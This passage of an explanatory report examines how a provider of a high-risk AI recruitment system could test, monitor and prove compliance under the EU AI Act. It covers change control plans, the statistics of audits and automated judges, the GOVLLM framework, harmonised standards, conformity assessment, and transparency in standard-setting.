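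CERRE also describes a gap that no single assessment would close. One hospital system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A routine update could improve the first system but make the second worse, even though nobody had changed the second. The same could happen if an employer passed the recruitment system's decisions to another company's interview software.

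### Changes planned in advance

If a system keeps learning after release, its changes don't require a new assessment as long as the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, such changes are not substantial modifications.

It is less clear how this applies to the recruitment system, whose model does not learn from the applications it handles and changes only when the supplier replaces it. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes whether or not the system learns, and CERRE thinks a sufficiently broad initial assessment might cover a model swap. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not settle how precise the plan must be. A plan that says only "we may update the model" is surely too vague, but the supplier cannot name every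 future version in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has worked out a similar idea in more detail. Under its current guidance for devices with AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application each time.

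FDA's guidance is not binding. Its 2024 version divides the testing protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A plan does not give manufacturers general permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

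One update under such a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

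Few manufacturers have used this route so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found an authorised plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers could not say why uptake was low.

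The recruitment provider could use the same format. Its plan might allow a newer version of the supplier's model if, with it, the system rejects at most 12 of 400 qualified applicants from a fresh sample and loses at most two points of recall on scans. The plan should also limit retries. A version that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants has about a 3.5% chance of passing the first test by luck. If the provider tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%.

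One large difference from the American system is that providers of recruitment systems carry out their own conformity assessment, so the provider would be approving its own plan. In the US, an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the manufacturer may rely on it.

### What a weekly audit of 100 outputs can detect

The simplest way to monitor the system is for recruiters to check a random sample of its decisions. Checking 100 a week would take them about a working day.

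If the true error rate is 10%, recruiters will find ten errors in an average week. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

Weeks with 7 or 13 errors are therefore quite normal, and the provider needs an alarm limit high enough that they don't trigger it. If it investigates whenever recruiters find 18 or more errors, it will get a false alarm in about 1% of weeks, or about once every two years. The table shows how quickly this rule would detect a real rise.

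| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 20 weeks |
| 15% | 24% | 4 weeks |
| 20% | 73% | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 30% | 99.8% | 1 week |

An increase in the error rate to 30% is obvious immediately, but an increase to 12% is hard to distinguish from random variation for months, during which the system makes about 750 extra wrong decisions.

The provider can shorten the wait with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up each week's excess over the expected number of errors. Even if the rise is small, the total will cross a set limit if the rise persists. With the same rate of false alarms, such a chart would detect a rise to 12% in roughly 10 weeks.

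These figures assume that the provider knows the original error rate exactly. If it knows only that the system made 100 errors in a test of 1,000 applications, the true rate at release could have been from about 8% to 12%. If the provider accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, even unlimited later audits would then have only about a 68% chance of confirming a rise from 10% to 12%. It should therefore audit more heavily in the first weeks after release to establish a better baseline.

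A count of errors can also miss a serious change. Systems A and B both get 6% of decisions wrong, so this audit would not detect a change from one to the other. The provider would have to check rejections separately. If recruiters reviewed 100 rejected applicants each week, they would find about one qualified person with System A and about five with System B. An alarm triggered by five or more would detect a change from A to B within two weeks on average, with a false alarm in fewer than 1% of weeks.

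Auditing rejections also partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes. The system is meant to compare applicants with the vacancy, and recruiters can check that from the documents without anyone being hired. The recruiters should not know what the system decided, or they may just agree with it. The audit cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. If the provider wants to make claims about that, employers would have to interview or hire some of them.

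### Signals that arrive sooner or later than an audit

Drift tests compare recent inputs with those in the original test and need no labels. The provider could track the share of CVs that are scans, the length of CVs, the mix of occupations and the languages applicants use. With about 1,900 applications a week, a rise in scans from 5% to 8% would be noticeable within a week.

A drift test on the inputs shows only that the applications have changed, and the system may still work well on the new ones. In a large enough sample, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the provider should base its alarms on the size of a change and its likely effect on decisions. The test would also fail to detect that half-time work had begun to count in full, because the CVs would look the same as before.

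Delayed outcomes, such as complaints, interview results and whether new staff pass their probation, are closer to what employers care about. But a probation result may come six months after the decision, by which time the supplier could have replaced the model. Most of these outcomes also concern only the people the system accepted.

An automated judge can examine every written reason as soon as the system produces it. The judge in the correction example catches 60% of unsound reasons and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If the share of unsound reasons rose from 10% to 12%, the share the judge flags would rise from 7.8% to 9.0%. With 1,900 reasons a week, the provider would detect this small increase in about three weeks on average, while the weekly human audit would take 20 weeks.

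But an update can also change the judge's error rates. If the judge now caught only 50% of the unsound reasons, it would still flag 7.8% of all reasons, so its chart would stay flat while the system got worse. The provider therefore needs the judge for quick warnings and the human sample to check that the judge still works.

### A monitoring framework that checks its judges

Dussert has built an open-source framework, GOVLLM, around this kind of live monitoring. She calls the assumption that a system remains compliant after passing one assessment the "compliance fiction". In GOVLLM, automated judges score a model's responses against criteria such as data privacy and human oversight. A new model must reach set scores and then get a person's approval before deployment. If its scores later fall below a threshold, the framework automatically suspends it for a new evaluation.

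The framework checks the judges in two ways while they work. It looks for contradictions, such as a judge that describes a violation but marks the response as compliant. It also compares the judges with one another and refers the response to a person when the judges disagree by more than a set amount, though errors that all the judges share would still get through.

Dussert also tested the judges on 49 labelled cases, each with four yes-or-no questions. The four judges were small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters that ran on a laptop. They answered the questions in three different orders. The table shows how often their answers matched the labels; guessing would score about 50%.

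| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

On data privacy, Phi-4-mini's agreement fell by 25 points when Dussert mixed the order of the questions. Mistral 7B was unaffected by order but hardly better than guessing. In a separate test, its explanations matched its scores 93% of the time, so it would have done well on a check for contradictions.

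Averaging the four judges gave 61.8% agreement, below the best single judge's 69.1%. Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. However, Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the judge for each criterion and to measure the panel, so the gain is probably overstated. She puts the uncertainty for a single criterion at 15 to 30 points either way, and experts have not yet validated the labels.

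GOVLLM can detect falling scores and suspend a model after release, but Dussert has not validated this on data from a system in use. Her results also come from small models, and larger ones might judge better. Before relying on a similar framework, the recruitment provider could replay old applications through a copy of its system deliberately altered to have a known error rate of 12% or 30%, and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

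## What do standards and conformity assessment accept as proof?

The recruitment provider now has to turn its test results, assurance case and monitoring plan into proof of compliance. Under the Act, it can either follow a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request, or design its own solution and justify it. For accuracy and robustness, only the second option is available so far, because the standards are unfinished.

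### How a standard gains legal force

EU product laws have relied on harmonised standards for technical detail since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission starts the process by sending a request to a European standards body. For AI, it asked CEN and Cenelec, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The national bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society. Commission officials attend meetings and review drafts but have no vote and do not write the text.

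A finished draft goes to enquiry, a consultation in which the national bodies and anyone else with an interest can comment. CEN and Cenelec then approve and publish the standard, but publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission next checks whether the standard reflects the law and meets the request. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and following the standard then gives a presumption of conformity.

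This presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards. If the recruitment provider follows a referenced accuracy standard and an authority still doubts the system, the authority would have to show that the system breaks Article 15. Without such a standard, the provider would have to show that it complies, even though the system would reject the same number of qualified applicants in both cases.

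Annex Z of each standard lists the parts of the Act that the standard covers, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those parts. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a referenced standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. Following a standard is always voluntary.

### What the Commission asked for

In its 2025 request, the European Commission told the standards bodies to require providers to select accuracy metrics and levels, declare them, measure them reliably and validate their effectiveness. The recruitment provider would cover the first three steps by setting its 5% limit on the share of qualified applicants rejected, declaring that limit in the instructions for use and testing it on 400 qualified applicants.

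Validating a metric's effectiveness is harder. On the most natural reading, the provider must show criterion validity, for example that versions with better test scores also do better in later audits. A standard that spelled this out would address the validity problems of benchmarks more directly than Article 15 does.

The request is less specific about robustness. The standard must cover everything in Article 15(4), but this part of the request does not mention metrics or measurement, so CEN and Cenelec could satisfy it with a list of precautions. However, a general clause calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" in all the standards where applicable, so a robustness standard without tests would be hard to defend.

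The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. This need not include research that is still experimental, so the standards could leave out some of the best methods for checking automated judges. For example, JTC 21 could reasonably decide that prediction-powered inference is too new to prescribe. Providers could still use it, but they would have to justify it themselves.

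### Where the standards stand in December 2026

CEN and Cenelec missed the original April 2025 deadline and the extended August 2025 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026, one standard had a reference in the Official Journal and the others were still in development.

The first standard approved under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says it was approved in June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission's decision on it, 2026/2274, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The table compares its progress with that of the accuracy and robustness standards.

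| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | Accuracy and robustness (EN 18229, parts 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 | The same request |
| Draft for enquiry | October 2025 | None listed in the German register |
| Approval | June 2026 | Still to come |
| Publication | July 2026 | Still to come |
| Reference in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Still to come |

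Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, part 2 of a planned standard called the AI trustworthiness framework. JTC 21 has since given each its own part. In the register of DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the project for part 4, on accuracy, to 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for part 5, on robustness. This date probably marks the split rather than the start of the work, because a working draft of the joint text existed in October 2025.

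The German register is partly out of date. DIN still lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although it covers transparency, according to the abstract. A provider that ordered the January 2027 draft by title would probably receive the wrong document.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC set up a small drafting group in October 2025 for six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version. A first edition could therefore give a presumption of conformity despite flaws that commenters pointed out during the enquiry.

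EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would need to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 for their references to be published there by 2 December 2027, when the rules begin to apply to recruitment systems. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026.

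Even a finished accuracy standard is unlikely to specify how many qualified applicants the recruitment provider may reject. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The standard could still require providers to report uncertainty, describe their test data and give results for each group of people.

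### Why a quality-management standard does not settle accuracy

EN 18286 sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. The final wording may differ, but the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must include numerical limits, or other verifiable measures, for accepting the results. The tests must follow best practice and be reproducible.

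The draft prescribes no metric, sample size or pass mark. It refers readers to part 2 of the trustworthiness framework for accuracy testing, but part 2 no longer covers accuracy.

Suppose two companies follow these rules perfectly, with sound procedures for planning and recording tests. One lets its system reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and the other allows 20%. Each tests its system, meets its own limit and files the results. If each receives 10,000 qualified applicants a year, the first system could reject up to 500 and the second up to 2,000.

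An auditor would have some grounds to question the 20% limit. The draft defines verification as confirming that the system meets its specified requirements. Validation also covers whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. An auditor could argue that a system that misses a fifth of qualified people is inadequate for recruitment, but the draft gives no criterion for judging adequacy.

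The draft's list of the legal provisions it covers also leaves out Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. The list contains Article 17, on quality management, Article 72, on monitoring after release, and one sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. If the final list is the same, a provider could follow every clause of EN 18286 and have no presumption that its system is accurate or robust.

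The standard can still make test evidence more trustworthy. A provider that sets its limits in advance and records every result will find it harder to hide a failed test. The draft also requires the provider to decide which checks it needs on components from other companies, and to control those components through its quality system. The recruitment provider would therefore need a procedure for testing updates to the supplier's language model. In its recruitment example, the draft calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about which potential impacts to investigate.

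### Who carries out the assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before release, that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, the procedure depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including recruitment | Internal control, under Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
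| Biometric systems in Annex III, in other cases | Assessment of the quality system and technical documentation, under Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, which then includes the AI requirements | The body that the product law requires |

Under internal control, the recruitment provider does the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to see any test results before release. The provider checks that its quality-management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the AI system in an EU database.

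A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state to carry out conformity assessment. Suppose a company sells a system that recognises banned football fans in a crowd, in a country that permits this. If harmonised standards covered all the requirements and the company followed them, it could assess the system itself. Only the quality-management standard is available, so the company has to use a notified body. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, takes the notified body's place.

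When standards are missing, biometric systems therefore need outside assessment but recruitment systems do not, although recruitment providers have equally little guidance on how to test accuracy. According to Recital 125, lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment at first, partly because of how much experience professional certifiers had. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses.

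For regulated products, the AI requirements are checked as part of an assessment that the product needs anyway. The medical-device assessor for the skin-cancer app discussed earlier, for example, would also examine the app's accuracy under Article 15. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the original text of Article 43(3), a manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Manufacturers cannot do so for now because the AI standards are missing.

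### What the file must contain

The main evidence in every procedure is the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act describes its contents, and several items concern testing:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects;
- the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
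- the expected overall accuracy, the accuracy for particular groups, and the system's limitations;
- the harmonised standards that the provider has applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of its own solutions.

On a natural reading, "all test reports" means a provider that tried 20 versions of its instructions must file every report it wrote on them, not only the one on the best version. An assessor could then check whether luck had inflated the best score.

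Annex IV neither requires nor rules out benchmarks, automated judges or red-teaming. Whatever the method, an assessor must be able to follow how the provider reached its conclusion from the test. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards and the draft of EN 18286 both call for reproducible tests. Under the checklist, the tests should also be able to demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

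A benchmark meets these requirements most easily, as long as the assessor can get the same version of the system. An automated judge needs more care, because nobody can rerun it if it uses a hosted model that the supplier later withdraws. The provider should keep the judge's version, prompt, settings and verdicts, along with the outputs it judged and the recruiters' labels. An assessor could then recalculate the judge's error rates without access to the model.

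An assessor cannot reproduce a red team's search in the same way, because another team would think of different attacks. But the assessor can rerun the successful attacks and check how the testers counted them. If the search found nothing, the assessor has only the record of what the testers tried.

### What an assessor can check

Under Annex VII, notified bodies examine the technical documentation and can get full access to the training and test data where they need it. They can demand more evidence or further tests. If a provider's tests do not satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. As a last resort, they can ask for access to the model and its parameters.

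These powers do not apply to the recruitment system before release, but Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities similar access to documentation and data after release. The first outsider to read the provider's test reports could therefore be an authority investigating a rejected applicant's complaint.

Some of the most useful checks take little time. Suppose an authority examines version 3.3, which rejected 10 of 400 qualified applicants in the provider's test. Within minutes, an official could recalculate the interval and check whether all 400 had applied to the same few employers. A recruiter working for the authority could relabel 100 test applications in about a day. If 4% of the original labels were wrong, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

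Repeating the whole measurement takes more work. The authority might collect 60 new applications from qualified people and require the system to accept every one. If it did, the rule of three would put the rejection rate below 5% with 95% confidence. But a system whose true rejection rate is 2.5% would have only about a 22% chance of accepting all 60, so the authority would usually fail a system that meets the limit. A fairer test would need hundreds of applications, much like the provider's own.

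Assessors will therefore probably rely heavily on the provider's measurements and focus on how the provider made them. They can easily spot a missing interval or an unsuitable metric, but they will find it harder, especially if they have never worked in recruitment, to judge whether next year's applicants will resemble those in the test.

### What happens without a standard

A provider without a harmonised standard still has to comply. Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail and list any other standards or technical specifications it used. The recruitment provider could cite international standards, NIST's guidance or published research. None of these would shift the burden of proof, but they could help show that its choices were reasonable.

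One presumption in the Act does not depend on a standard. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet the data-quality requirement in Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting where customers will use it. The presumption does not cover accuracy, but it gives the provider another reason to test on applications from the right country and occupations. A provider that builds on another company's language model may struggle to use the presumption because it does not control the training data.

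The Commission could also fill the gap with common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself. Article 41 allows this if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no reference to a suitable harmonised standard is likely to be published within a reasonable period. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that chooses another solution must show that the solution is at least equivalent.

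In its reply to the Ombudsman, written before any AI standard had a reference, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance could help the recruitment provider choose its tests, but would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### International standards for testing

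ISO and IEC are working on several documents that could supply some of the missing detail. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists most of them as under development as of July 2026, although some parts of a series can appear before others.

| Standard | Subject | Possible use for the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing, based on existing standards for software testing | Planning the tests and recording how they were run |
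| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Defining the red team's task and report |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of generative systems that turn text into text | Testing the written reasons |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance measurement for classification and similar tasks | Calculating precision and recall |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | Testing how well the system reads CVs |

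A shared method would make results easier to compare. For example, if two red teams counted attempts the same way, an employer could learn more from comparing their success rates of 5% and 20%. The employer would still need to know how skilled the teams were, and no testing standard can establish whether 5% is low enough.

Some of these standards may also become European standards. The draft of EN 18286 lists a European version of ISO/IEC 23282 as a supporting standard and calls it "critical for demonstrating accuracy and robustness". The draft also says that the Official Journal will not cite every supporting standard, so a provider could follow one in full without gaining a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is already available, but it has not been cited under the Act either.

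Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The certificate shows that an auditor found the organisation's policies and procedures in order, not that any particular product is accurate. If the language model's supplier has one, the recruitment provider learns something about how the supplier manages its work, but not how well the model reads CVs.

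An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality-management rules in Article 17 either. The Commission compared the two and found that they differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard, which became EN 18286.

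### Should private bodies write these rules?

The case for standards is largely practical. Engineers who build and test AI systems know things that lawmakers do not, and a committee can revise a test method without amending the Act. Small companies can follow a common procedure instead of paying lawyers to interpret "appropriate". The Commission also notes that companies are the main users of standards and considers it reasonable for them to take an active part in drafting them.

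The objection is that some technical details are also choices about whose interests count. A standard could require providers to report the share of qualified applicants rejected in each ethnic group, or let them report only the overall share. It could treat a wrongful rejection as worse than a wrongful acceptance, or count them equally. Job applicants have a large stake in these choices but may never hear that a committee is making them.

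Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The code of conduct of CEN and Cenelec restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission said the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

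The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. This figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, and the Commission acknowledged that it had no official statistics. Outsiders cannot check the figure against a public list. Even if the figure is right, it does not show who writes most of the text or who can afford to attend every meeting.

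The two sides also disagree about when the public gains the right to see a standard. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this applies only once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. This confidentiality protects the commercial interests of CEN and Cenelec, which sell standards, but it also means the public can read the rules freely only after the main choices have been made.

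The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that the standards go through a meaningful review before it approves them. But she stressed that transparency matters in all procedures that shape how EU law works in practice, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

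Her decision answers the claim that the Commission neglected its duties, but it does not settle whether private committees should make these choices. If JTC 21 writes a vague standard that leaves the limit on wrongful rejections to providers, each company will make the same value choice with even less public scrutiny. The Commission could make the choice itself through common specifications, but it would need the engineers' expertise and would probably face lobbying from the same companies.

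Groups outside industry can influence standards. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, and when CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's approval, it said the standard strengthens safeguards for consumers. The European Trade Union Confederation, which leads the inclusiveness group, could press for the interests of job applicants when the accuracy draft reaches enquiry. It receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part.
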